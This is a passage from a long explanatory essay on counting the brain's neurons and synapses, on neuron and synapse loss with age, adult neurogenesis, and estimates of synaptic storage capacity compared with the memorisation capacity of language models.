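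Some of this comes from the study design. Nobody can count the neurons in a living person's brain, so every study compares old people with different, younger people. The oldest Danes were born some 75 years before the youngest and grew up with worse food and medical care. Haug estimated that people's height increased by about a millimetre with each year of birth, and in his data brain weight rose with body weight. If later generations started out with more neurons, a comparison of old and young would show a loss even if no individual had lost any. Pakkenberg and Gundersen found that body size had no influence on neuron number, but this only partly answers the problem, since childhood illness or poor nutrition might affect neurons without affecting height in the same proportion.

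The other main objection is that nobody examined the Danish brains for early Alzheimer's disease. In the part of the cortex that sends signals to the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming memories, people with early Alzheimer's had 48% fewer neurons than healthy people of similar age. Losses this large must begin before the symptoms do. Hidden disease is also common. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues cite a Brazilian collection that included 665 people with normal cognition when they died. Under the microscope, 22% of them met the criteria for some brain disease. Alzheimer's accounted for 57% of those cases, so about one in eight of the 665 had it.

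If one old person in eight had hidden Alzheimer's and the others had lost no neurons, the affected people would need to have lost about three quarters of their neocortical neurons to produce the 9.5% average decline in the Danish study. Even diagnosed patients had lost only about half in the areas studied. Undetected disease was probably much more common among the oldest Danes than in the Brazilian collection as a whole, so it could still account for a good part of the decline, though probably not all of it.

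Two criticisms in the review by Peters and his co-authors weaken each other, though one of them may be right. The same Danish group had used its counting method on patients with Alzheimer's-type dementia and found no overall loss of neocortical neurons, which the reviewers take as a sign that the sampling misses the areas the disease damages most. They also suggest that early, unnoticed Alzheimer's could explain the losses the group found in people without dementia. But if the method can't detect the losses in people with full dementia, it is unlikely to detect those caused by the disease's early stage.

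A third complaint, that the counts are inconsistent, is harder to answer. In 1990 the Danish group reported 13.7 billion neurons in the right hemispheres of five 80-year-old men, which suggests more than 27 billion for both sides. In 1997 its average for men of all ages was 23 billion. The gap is about twice the number of neurons that people lose in a lifetime, according to the 1997 study.

Studies of monkeys avoid most of these problems. Old laboratory monkeys have had the same food and medical care as young ones, and Peters and his colleagues report no indication that they get Alzheimer's disease. Early counts in monkeys suggested losses of up to 20%, as in people, but later counts found no loss in the visual, motor or prefrontal cortex. Electron microscopy also showed almost no dying neurons in these areas and none of the scars that dead ones should leave. Yet old monkeys do worse than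 young ones on several kinds of mental test, so something other than neuron loss must explain the difference.

### The rat evidence

Rats are the strongest exception. *Age-related neuronal loss in the rat brain* (Morterá and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) used the fractionator to count neurons in 38 rats aged one to 22 months. The average neuron count for the whole brain rose from 112 million at one month to 195 million at three months, when a rat is a young adult, and then fell. By 22 months the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum each had 30% fewer neurons than at three months. The olfactory bulb, which handles smell, was down by 23% at 12 months, and the hippocampus by 32%. The brains kept getting heavier throughout, so weighing them would not have shown the loss.

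The fractionator does not use tissue volume, so the shrinkage error cannot have caused this result. But the groups were small, with three rats at 22 months and six at 12 months, and other rat studies disagree. In 1996 Rapp and Gallagher counted neurons throughout the hippocampus of rats they had first tested for spatial learning, and found no loss with age, even in the old rats that had learned worst. A survey of gene activity in 1.2 million cells from 16 regions of the mouse brain also suggests that few neurons are lost. According to *Homeostatic conflict as a driver for brain aging*, mature neurons mostly survive to 18 months, late middle age for a mouse, although many of the genes they use for synapses and axons have become less active by then.

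Rats may also be a poor guide to people. The rats in the fractionator study gained 72 million neurons between their first and second months, an increase of 65%, and no human study has found a comparable increase in adolescence. Rats, whose neuron numbers rise so much in youth, may also lose more neurons with age than people do.

### Losses in particular places

The total number of neurons can stay level while a small part of the brain loses many of them. The clearest human example is in the cerebellum. Andersen, Gundersen and Pakkenberg (2003), in *Aging of the human cerebellum*, studied 19 men aged 19 to 84 and found no overall loss of granule cells or Purkinje cells, but the anterior lobe had about 40% fewer of each in old age. This lobe helps control posture, muscle tone and walking, all of which often get worse with age.

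The overall result does not rule out a large loss in the anterior lobe. If that lobe held a tenth of the cerebellum's 109 billion granule cells, a 40% loss there would remove more than four billion neurons. That is twice the Danish estimate of neuron loss in the entire neocortex, but only 4% of the cerebellum's granule cells, which a study of 19 men could easily miss. The fractionator study *Do age and sex impact on the absolute cell numbers* also found stable numbers from age 25 to 92, but it counted each cerebellum as a whole and could not have detected a change confined to one lobe. It also found that neuron numbers in the inner part of women's temporal lobes declined slightly after age 50.

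The human evidence for the hippocampus and the tissue next to it is inconsistent. Peters and his co-authors compare three studies that all used modern three-dimensional methods to count neurons in people without dementia.

| Area | West and Gundersen, 1990 | West, 1993 | Simic and colleagues, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA1 | Some loss | No loss | 67% loss |
| CA4 | No loss | 31% loss | No loss |
| Subiculum | No loss | 52% loss | 32% loss |

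No area shows the same result in all three. Either people vary greatly in the neurons they lose here, or the sampling was unreliable.

Some small clusters of neurons seem to shrink with age more consistently. *On Cell Loss and Selective Vulnerability of Neuronal Populations in Parkinson's Disease* (Giguère, Burke Nanni and Trudeau, 2018) cites nine reports of age-related decline in the substantia nigra, whose neurons supply dopamine to the circuits that control movement, and two in the locus coeruleus, which supplies noradrenaline to much of the brain. One study it lists found that people with Parkinson's had about 80% fewer neurons in the substantia nigra than healthy young people and about 75% fewer than healthy old people. If both figures are right, the healthy old people had about a fifth fewer than the young ones. Losing every neuron in either cluster would severely disable a person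 but would not noticeably change the total of 86 billion.

There is less evidence for other regions. García-Amado and Prensa (2012), in *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers*, found that neuron numbers in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, tended to fall with age, but they had only seven brains and had not set out to study ageing. *Effect of age and sex differences* reports that, in tissue without disease, the neurons that excite other cells and those that inhibit them both declined significantly with age as a proportion of all cells. However, the proportion of blood-vessel cells rose over the same ages. Like density, the proportion of neurons can fall without any neurons being lost. If a sample has 50 neurons among 100 cells and ten more blood-vessel cells grow, the proportion of neurons falls from 50% to about 45%.

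### Dementia, and why healthy brains shrink

Dementia causes much greater losses, and in different places. Hyman's group counted neurons in a fold of the temporal lobe where information from several senses comes together. Among 17 people without dementia, aged 50 to 90, the number did not fall with age, and one person in their early twenties had the same number. The 34 people with Alzheimer's disease had lost 53% of these neurons. Parkinson's disease does similar damage to the substantia nigra, where 40 to 60% of the dopamine neurons have usually died by the time of diagnosis. Peters and his co-authors argue that such losses are not a more extreme form of normal ageing, because they follow a pattern not seen in healthy old brains.

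Hyman told the Harvard Gazette that a few of the people his group studied had lost half the cells in the memory area next to the hippocampus and had never complained of problems, although doctors who tested them regularly had found signs of poor short-term memory. He took this as evidence that the brain has a large reserve. If people do lose a few per cent of their neurons, a reserve that large would make the effect hard to predict.

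Brain scans of 70 healthy people aged 30 to 80 showed an average decrease in brain size of 6%. Much of this shrinkage is in the white matter, so it does not prove that neurons are dying, as people often assume. Walløe and colleagues report that white matter shrinks with age by 28% in the cerebral hemispheres and 26% in the cerebellum. The bodies of Purkinje cells also shrink by a third, although the total number of these cells stays the same. Glial cells are lost as well. Fabricius and colleagues found 41 billion of them in the neocortex of their youngest group of women and 29 billion in the oldest, a much clearer difference than the one in neurons. Many of the missing cells were the type that wraps axons in myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up their signals. An old brain may therefore work more slowly even though nearly all of its neurons are still alive.

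### Do adults make new neurons?

Adult brains contain stem cells that can produce neurons. According to *Homeostatic conflict as a driver for brain aging*, their output is minor, limited to a few regions, and falls sharply with age. In humans, the main dispute is whether adults produce any neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus.

The best-known estimate of the rate uses carbon-14 from nuclear weapons tests. Tests above ground in the 1950s and early 1960s greatly increased the level of carbon-14 in the air, and the level has been falling since. The carbon enters plants, then people, and then the DNA of any cell that is forming at the time. Because a neuron doesn't divide again, its DNA keeps roughly the carbon-14 level of the year it formed. Spalding and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of hippocampal neurogenesis in adult humans*, measured this level in neurons from the hippocampus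 after death. They calculated that each hippocampus gains about 700 neurons a day in adult life, with only a modest decline in old age. That replaces about 1.75% a year of the neurons that are subject to renewal. They inferred the rate by fitting a model to an average over huge numbers of cells, rather than by observing new neurons, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

Five years later, two groups looked for the young neurons themselves and reached opposite conclusions. Both stained tissue for proteins that immature neurons make, chiefly doublecortin. Sorrells and colleagues (2018) examined 59 samples taken at autopsy or during epilepsy surgery. They found many young neurons in infants, few in older children and none in adults. Boldrini and colleagues (2018) examined the hippocampi of 28 healthy people aged 14 to 79 and estimated that even the oldest had thousands of immature neurons.

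Much of the argument since then has concerned the doublecortin stain. Doublecortin can become undetectable if tissue is fixed too late after death or left too long in fixative, so finding none doesn't prove that there was none in life. A cell that does contain doublecortin may not be a new neuron, because it may have formed in childhood and matured very slowly. Evidence of the dividing cells that produce new neurons would settle the matter.

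Dumitru and colleagues (2025), a team that shares members with Spalding's, looked for dividing precursors of neurons. They measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from people who had died at ages from birth to 78, used a marker of cell division to pick out nuclei from the rare dividing cells, and trained a computer program to recognise the precursors. They found dividing precursors in adults, though some adults had many more than others and some had none that the team could detect. This makes it hard to maintain that no adult forms new neurons, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 700 a day, because counting precursors at the moment of death doesn't measure how many of the cells they produce survive.

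The dispute makes little difference to the total number of neurons. If each hippocampus gained 700 neurons a day, the two would gain about half a million a year and 36 million in 70 years. That is 0.04% of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and most of the new ones would replace neurons that had died in the same place. At the Danish rate of loss, the neocortex would lose about 60 neurons for each one that formed in the hippocampus. The new neurons could not make up for those losses anyway, because they stay in the hippocampus. Bhardwaj and colleagues (2006) used carbon-14 dating and found that neurons in the neocortex were as old as the people they came from.

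## Synapses: number, change with age and storage capacity

Learning changes synapses far more than it changes the number of neurons. Synapses can strengthen or weaken, and neurons can form new synapses and lose old ones throughout life. The number of synapses is therefore a better guide than the number of neurons to how much a brain could store, but it is much less certain. Published figures for the adult human brain range from about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a tenfold difference, whereas the highest credible neuron count is little more than twice the lowest.

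### How researchers estimate the number

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain, so researchers count them in small samples, mostly of neocortex, and scale up. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* starts from stereological studies that give the neocortex 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. It found no convincing counts for the rest of the brain, so it roughly estimated the total from the neocortex's share of the brain's volume (about 80%) and energy use (about 44%). The whole brain has about 1.8 × 10^14 synapses (1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 0.8) if they are spread in proportion to volume, or about 3.2 × 10^14 (1.4 × 10^14 ÷ 0.44) if they are spread in proportion to energy use.

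The cerebellum holds 80% of the brain's neurons but probably only a small share of its synapses. Its 69 billion granule cells receive only a handful of synapses each, and even at ten per cell they would have 0.7 trillion in total. Its Purkinje cells have up to 200,000 each, but there are only about 28 million of them, so they have at most 5.6 trillion. Together, these two cell types account for less than 4% of the lower estimate for the whole brain, although this calculation leaves out the cerebellum's other cell types.

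Some of the highest published totals ignore this difference. AI Impacts traced a figure of 7 × 10^14 to a Wikipedia article that multiplied 7,000 synapses by 100 billion neurons, although 7,000 was an average for the neocortex alone. Other high figures reflect disagreement about the neocortex itself. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published averages from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. The highest comes from small blocks of cortex containing 158 neurons in total. The average varied from 16,000 in one layer to 100,000 in another, but the 100,000 was based on only five neurons. At 30,000 synapses each, 20 billion neocortical neurons would have 6 × 10^14 synapses. A total of 1 to 3 × 10^14 has the best support, but the evidence doesn't rule out a total several times higher.

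### Fewer connections, more ability

The number of synapses rises steeply in early childhood and then falls through a process called pruning. The usual explanation is that a young brain forms connections freely, and which of them survive depends on activity. A widely repeated estimate gives a three-year-old about 10^15 synapses and an adult between 1 and 5 × 10^14. This would mean that people lose between half and nine tenths of their synapses as they grow up. These figures deserve little weight, because AI Impacts quotes them from the same Wikipedia passage that misapplied the figure of 7,000.

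Between three and twenty, a person learns to read, calculate, plan and argue, yet has fewer synapses at twenty than at three. This is a counterexample to the idea that a brain's ability rises and falls with the number of its parts. It doesn't prove that pruning causes the improvement, because the child is also gaining experience and her axons are becoming better insulated.

Adult brains also replace connections without much change in the total. According to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, the turnover of dendritic spines, the tiny bulbs on which most excitatory synapses sit, reaches 15% a day in the sensory cortex of adult rodents and 5% a day in the motor cortex. Two counts a month apart could therefore match even if many of the synapses had been replaced.

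### Old monkeys under the electron microscope

A light microscope can show neurons, but seeing synapses clearly requires an electron microscope and very thin slices of tissue. Most of the detailed work on how synapses age comes from monkeys, whose brains researchers can preserve within moments of death. It concentrates on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that supports working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds.

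*Network Models Predict That Pyramidal Neuron Hyperexcitability and Synapse Loss* (Ibañez, Luebke and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Peters's group that found that macaques continuously lose both excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, with the loss detectable by middle age. Monkeys that lose more synapses tend to have worse working memory. The synapses lost are small ones, mostly on thin spines, and neuroscientists think these synapses help neurons keep firing after a stimulus has gone.

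Glavis-Bloom, Vanderlip and colleagues (2023), in *Violation of the ultrastructural size principle in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same pattern in marmosets, small monkeys that live for about ten years. They compared one young adult with two animals aged over nine. In their memory test, a marmoset had to touch whichever picture on a screen was new, with another picture added after each correct answer. One of the old marmosets learned to do this well, and the other never did better than chance. Both had a lower density of synapses than the young one, but their densities did not differ significantly from each other. The impaired animal differed from the other two in that its mitochondria, which supply synapses with energy, were not bigger in bigger synapses.

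Three animals can't establish how ageing affects marmosets. The statistical test compared eight patches of tissue from each animal, so it shows only that these patches differed, not that old marmosets generally differ from young ones. The result would look the same if the single young marmoset had unusually dense synapses. The study is more useful for showing that an old marmoset with few synapses can have a good memory, as one did.

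Synapse loss may not be the main reason that working memory declines with age. Ibañez and colleagues recorded from 324 neurons in slices of prefrontal cortex from 38 macaques and found that the neurons of older animals fired more in response to the same current. They then built a model network of 640 excitatory and 160 inhibitory neurons that holds a location in memory by continued firing. Making the excitatory neurons fire too easily damaged the network's memory much more than removing synapses did. When the neurons fired too easily, removing synapses as well partly offset the damage by reducing excitation. The model is simple and real brains may not work this way, but the result is a reason not to treat every missing synapse as lost capacity.

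### Scanning synapses in living people

Positron emission tomography (PET) can in principle follow one person over time, whereas electron microscopy requires dead tissue. A radiographer injects a tracer, a radioactive molecule that attaches to a chosen protein, and the scanner detects where it collects. Current synapse tracers attach to SV2A, a protein in the membranes of vesicles, the tiny sacs that hold a synapse's chemical signals. As far as anyone knows, all synapses contain SV2A.

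*Synaptic changes in psychiatric and neurological disorders* (Howes, Marcinkowska and colleagues, 2024) reviews five studies that used such a tracer to compare healthy people of different ages. The results depend on how each study quantified its scans. The more demanding method takes blood from an artery during the scan and compares the tracer in the brain with the tracer in the blood. Studies that used this method found less tracer in the brains of older people, especially in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. One study estimated a decline of 3.6% per decade in the caudate and 3.4% in part of the visual cortex. If the caudate figure holds throughout adult life, a 75-year-old would have about 17% less tracer there than a 25-year-old.

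The simpler method needs no arterial blood. It divides the signal from one region by that from a reference region, usually a patch of white matter that should contain hardly any synapses. One study using this ratio found no significant difference between old and young people, another found a decline of 1.7% per decade in the caudate, and a third found a modest correlation with age in the prefrontal cortex.

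Howes and colleagues suggest that changes in the reference region may explain the inconsistency. They report that its signal rises with age, but a fall would be a better explanation, because a rise would exaggerate a decline and the ratio studies found smaller declines than the others. For example, if the caudate gave a signal of 10 in both young and old, while the reference gave 2.0 in the young and 2.2 in the old, the ratio would fall from 5.0 to 4.5. The old would seem to have lost 9% of their synapses when they had lost none. The review's table lists two studies in which the reference signal fell with age. In the study that found a 3.6% decline in the caudate, the reference region declined by 2.1% per decade. Dividing the caudate signal by the reference signal leaves a decline of 1.5%, close to the 1.7% that the ratio study reported.

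Both methods estimate the amount of a protein, not the number of synapses. The tracer also attaches to things other than SV2A. When volunteers took a drug that occupied more than 80% of their SV2A, the tracer signal fell by only 55 to 68%, which implies that roughly a fifth to a third of it came from this other binding. Two scans of the same person can also differ by 3 to 9%, as much as ageing might change the signal in one or two decades. All five studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time, so those born earlier may always have had less SV2A.

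PET is also least sensitive to the loss of small synapses that the macaque studies found. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, showed in rats that larger synapses have more vesicles in position to release their contents. If small synapses made up half of the total but held only a fifth of the vesicles, losing half of the small ones would remove 25% of all synapses but only 10% of the SV2A. A small decline on a scan could therefore reflect a larger decline in the number of synapses. Still, neither kind of evidence suggests that healthy people lose most of their synapses in old age.

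### How much one synapse can store

Information is measured in bits. A switch with two positions stores one bit, because reading it answers one yes-or-no question. A system with four distinguishable states stores two bits, one with eight stores three, and one with N stores log2 N. To calculate a synapse's capacity in bits, researchers need to know how many different strengths it can reliably have.

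Bartol and colleagues used still images to estimate how precisely the brain sets the strength of synapses. The size of a spine's head is closely related to the strength of its synapse, and activity on both sides of the synapse adjusts that size. Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have had the same incoming signals and the same receiving cell, so their spine heads would be the same size if the brain set strengths with perfect precision. Any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

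They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, which contained 287 complete spines, and found ten such pairs. Tissue from two more rats supplied another seven. Paired spines were nearly identical in size, with a standard deviation typically 8.3% of the pair's average, whether the spines were small or large. Across all spines, the largest head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.

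Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With an error of 8.3%, each size must be about 17% larger than the one before. The sixtyfold range therefore holds log(60) ÷ log(1.17), or about 26, distinct sizes, equivalent to log2 26, or 4.7 bits. Some popular accounts report this as "4.7 states", which would be only 2.2 bits.

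The result doesn't depend heavily on the threshold. Requiring 76% accuracy reduces the number of sizes to 23 and the capacity to 4.5 bits. A more serious limitation is that the brain can't read a synapse's size directly. A synapse often fails to release anything when a spike arrives, so its effect varies from one spike to the next. If it releases only one time in ten, averaging out this randomness to within 8.3% takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. Bartol and colleagues think that chemical processes inside the spine do this averaging when they set the spine's size. A neuron that has to respond to a single spike can't average in this way.

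Members of the same group later revised the method in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). The original calculation assumed that spines come in every size between the smallest and largest, even where the sample had gaps. It was also sensitive to extremes, since adding one very large spine from an older study raised the number of sizes to 39. The new method sorts the measured spines into bins, each just wide enough to cover the typical difference within a pair, and counts only bins that contain spines. It gives 24 sizes, or 25 with the same large spine added.

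If all 24 sizes were equally common, a synapse would store 4.59 bits. Some are much more common than others, so the average is 4.1 bits, equivalent to 17 equally common sizes. The agreement with the estimate of 4.7 bits is only limited support for either figure, because both calculations use the same block of tissue from one rat. The standard error on the 24 sizes is 5.4, but even large errors in the number of sizes make little difference to the number of bits, since doubling the number of sizes adds only one bit. Applying a figure from one layer of the rat hippocampus to the whole human brain is a greater source of doubt, and Samavat and colleagues note that the number of sizes differs between brain regions and changes with experience.

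### From 59 terabytes to 125 megabytes

If we take that step anyway, 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each would hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. The revised figure of 4.1 bits would give about 51 terabytes, and the higher synapse counts from AI Impacts would give about 106 to 188 terabytes at 4.7 bits.

Nowinski arrives at petabytes (thousands of terabytes) because he estimates the space a computer would need to record which neurons each synapse connects. Labels for the two neurons and their terminals take 14 bytes per synapse, so 43 trillion synapses would need about 600 terabytes. A brain doesn't have to store such labels, because its axons already lead to the right neurons. But the places where synapses form can still carry information. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* adds this information to that in synaptic strengths, and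 warns that counting possible states gives only an upper limit on capacity. An observer who could inspect every synapse might recover all the information, but a brain has to retrieve its memories through spikes.

Estimates based on what people remember are far lower. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used results from memory experiments to estimate how quickly people take in information that they still remember when tested later. His estimate was about two bits per second, which gave a total of about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) for an adult. That is less than a 400,000th of the capacity calculated from synapses. The tests covered material such as text and pictures, so they would have missed much of what people need to remember to ride a bicycle or recognise a voice.

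Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that the cortex stores at most about 10^11 bits, or roughly ten gigabytes. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information a language model also learns, such as grammar, vocabulary and facts about celebrities and insects, and that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. He multiplied by ten to cover the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount, and he thought that rate was, if anything, too high.

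In June 2024 he raised the upper limit to about 10^12 bits, or 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Stored efficiently as text, the books would take up perhaps three gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and he may have retained images of the pages. Even the higher limit is only a hundredth of a bit per synapse.

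### Why a brain might hold so little for its size

Much of the gap probably arises because synapses both store information and carry out the calculations that use it. A computer can keep a fact in one place in memory until a processor fetches it, but a brain has no separate processor. Byrnes suggests that if a thousand calculations need the same bit, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it. In the visual cortex, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches must each learn separately to detect edges, because a brain can't reuse parameters as an image network does.

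Noise is another likely reason. Neurons die, synapses sometimes fail to release neurotransmitter, and spines appear and disappear, so a memory that depended on one synapse would not last long. Spreading it across many synapses uses up capacity without adding content. Some synapses may also be innate parts of the brain's learning machinery, though Byrnes thinks this accounts for less than a factor of two.

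In his 2024 correction, Byrnes also suggests that learning itself may need spare capacity. A brain may keep track of a vast number of weak hunches, nearly all wrong, in case evidence for one builds up. These hunches take up capacity but don't count as knowledge. He compares this with the common finding that training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start.

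Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI and the brain, doubted that human memory could be so small. He argued that compressing it to a few gigabytes would greatly increase the computation needed to use it, and that people are unlikely to store less than language models because they are more capable. Byrnes replied that people's advantage comes from being able to work out how to do unfamiliar things, not from stored information. His reply is plausible, but his ceiling still depends on guesses, because nobody has measured how much of the cortex does what a language model does or how far the cortex's contents could be compressed.

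### Does anyone fill their memory?

At 100 bits per second, filling 59 terabytes would take about 150,000 years. This calculation assumes that every synapse can take new information until it is full, as a disk can, so it does not establish that nobody comes near the limit.

*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) models synapses that have only a limited number of strengths, as real ones seem to. When such synapses store something new, they automatically overwrite part of what they stored before, so a network of them can keep learning but gradually loses its older memories. This is why *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* measures capacity by how many further associations a network can store before it can no longer retrieve a given one.

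A person whose memory worked like this could be at the limit for most of her life and notice only ordinary forgetting. So we can't conclude that there is room to spare just because nobody reports a full memory. People also forget for other reasons, such as never having paid attention, so forgetting doesn't prove that there is a shortage. We can't tell from the number of synapses whether memory is near its limit, because that depends on how the brain protects old memories from new ones.

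### Bits per parameter in language models

Researchers can measure storage much more directly in a language model, because they choose all its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on strings of 64 symbols, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. If a trained model predicts a string perfectly, it must hold all 704 bits, because anyone who has the model needs no further bits to write the string down. If it predicts the string only partly, they need some further bits, and the model holds the rest. Adding up the bits held for each string gives the total that the model has memorised.

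As Morris and colleagues increased the number of strings, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across models of different sizes, the limit was close to 3.6 bits per parameter. Better training might allow models to store more, so they describe their figures as lower bounds.

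Other experiments give different ratios. Earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented biographies found about two bits per parameter when a model was trained on each fact 1,000 times, and one bit when it was trained on each fact 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two studies into a range of two to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for models that memorised random labels. The ratio evidently depends on the material and the training, so the figure of 3.6 does not apply to every model.

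In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) go further and dispute that storage grows in proportion to network size. They trained very small networks on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider network could store many more facts. They attribute the proportional growth others found to short training and poorly chosen settings.

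However, their parameter count excludes the embedding table, which holds a separate list of adjustable numbers for every person, place or thing in the data. This table grew with the dataset. Random facts can't be compressed, so if the rest of the network hardly grows, the table must hold most of the extra information. If the number of table entries grows in proportion to the number of facts, total parameters and total information grow at about the same rate. The experiment would then be compatible with a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

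At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the models trained on random strings had at most about 20 million parameters. Some estimates of how much a person can store are higher than this figure, and others are lower.

| Quantity | Bits | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 terabytes |
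| Capacity of 10^12 parameters at 3.6 bits | 3.6 × 10^12 | 450 gigabytes |
| Learned information in a brain, Byrnes's revised ceiling | 10^12 | 100 gigabytes |
| Learned information in a brain, Byrnes's original ceiling | 10^11 | 10 gigabytes |
| Information an adult remembers, Landauer's estimate | 10^9 | 125 megabytes |

The model's capacity is less than a hundredth of the brain's but several times Byrnes's upper estimate of what a person has learned. Comparing its capacity with a person's knowledge is unfair, because a model trained on ordinary text uses its parameters for grammar and reasoning as well as facts, just as a brain uses its synapses for more than memories. Byrnes's original upper estimate is especially unsuitable for this comparison because he derived it partly by comparing people with language models.

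Comparing one capacity with the other is fairer, but the two figures still measure different things. The 3.6 bits per parameter are information that a model can reproduce, while the 4.7 bits per synapse are differences in size that an anatomist can distinguish, whether or not the brain can use them. The 4.7 bits are more comparable to the 16 bits used to store each parameter, of which the models used about 3.5 for memorised data. Doubling the storage to 32 bits raised the amount memorised only to about 3.8. If a brain also used only 22% of the bits available, a synapse would hold about one bit instead of 4.7, and the whole brain about 13 terabytes. There is no particular reason to expect the same percentage in a brain, but the calculation shows how much the estimate of 59 terabytes could shrink if anyone could test a brain as Morris and colleagues tested their models.

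The models also learned under very different conditions from people. Each was trained on about two billion strings, counting repeats, so even when the dataset contained four million different strings, each appeared about 500 times. A person can remember a conversation after hearing it once, but would struggle to learn a single string of 64 random symbols, let alone 36,000 such strings.

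## Whether more neurons mean more ability: species, individuals and ages

The claim that ability rises with the number of computing elements rests on correlations, because nobody can add a billion neurons to a person's brain and see whether she gets better at mathematics. Researchers have looked for these correlations between species, between people, and across the adult lifespan.

### The case from animals

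A cow and a chimpanzee both have brains of about 400 grams, and a capybara's brain weighs about as much as a rhesus monkey's. Yet the animals in each pair differ greatly in ability, so brain weight must be a poor guide to it. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons is a better guide. Because rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, she calculates that a rodent with a human-sized brain would have only about 12 billion neurons, a seventh of the human number.

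An older way to predict a species' ability is the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain weight with the weight expected for its body. Humans score highest, with brains about seven times the expected weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The quotient also depends on the formula used to calculate expected brain weight. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, notes that researchers assume brain weight rises with body weight raised to a power anywhere from 0.55 to 0.8. For an animal 16 times as heavy as the reference species, the expected brain is 4.6 times as heavy with the lower power and 9.2 times as heavy with the higher one, so the choice of power can double or halve the animal's score.

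Herculano-Houzel suggests a simpler alternative, that the number of neurons in the human brain, the largest of any primate, may be enough to explain human abilities. This number is what a primate brain of that size should have. In 2009 she also made the testable prediction that humans have more neurons than any other animal.

### Elephants and the cerebellum

The prediction failed. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of an adult male African elephant, three times the human figure. Nearly all of them, 251 billion, were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but held only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

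Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum best matched cognitive ability. Afterwards, she and her colleagues limited the claim to the cortex. They argued that the elephant's cerebellum is a special case. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, while the elephant has 45, and the extra neurons may control the trunk or process the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. With the usual ratio, the elephant would have about 30 billion neurons in total, far fewer than a human. This explanation may be right, but they reached it after seeing the result, which comes from one animal.

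Leaving out the cerebellum in every species is harder to justify. Fiez and Stoodley (2024) point out in *Small but Mighty* that its outer parts connect to the areas of cortex involved in language and other kinds of thought. All the well-studied people born without a cerebellum had problems with movement and cognition, such as late speech and poor results at school, although such people are sometimes said to be unaffected. The evidence from adults with cerebellar damage is less consistent. They don't lose language, but their speech and their processing of sentences become badly timed. The cerebellum therefore seems to help with thinking, though probably much less than its 80% share of the brain's neurons would suggest. If so, some neurons contribute more to thinking than others, and a total that counts them all equally can't measure capacity.

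### Two rankings of whales and humans

There is no agreed ranking of species even by number of cortical neurons. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports stereological counts for ten long-finned pilot whales, which averaged 37.2 billion neocortical neurons, almost twice the human figure by the same method. Walløe and colleagues list 15 billion for the harbour porpoise, whose brain weighs 413 grams. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that another method, the isotropic fractionator, found a quarter as many cortical neurons in that species as stereology had.

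| Species | Cortical neurons by stereology (billions) | Cortical neurons by fractionator (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 | about 3 (predicted) |
| Human | 19 (women), 23 (men) | 16 |
| Harbour porpoise | 15 | no count |
| Minke whale | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Gorilla and orangutan | no count | about 8 |
| African elephant | no count | 5.6 |

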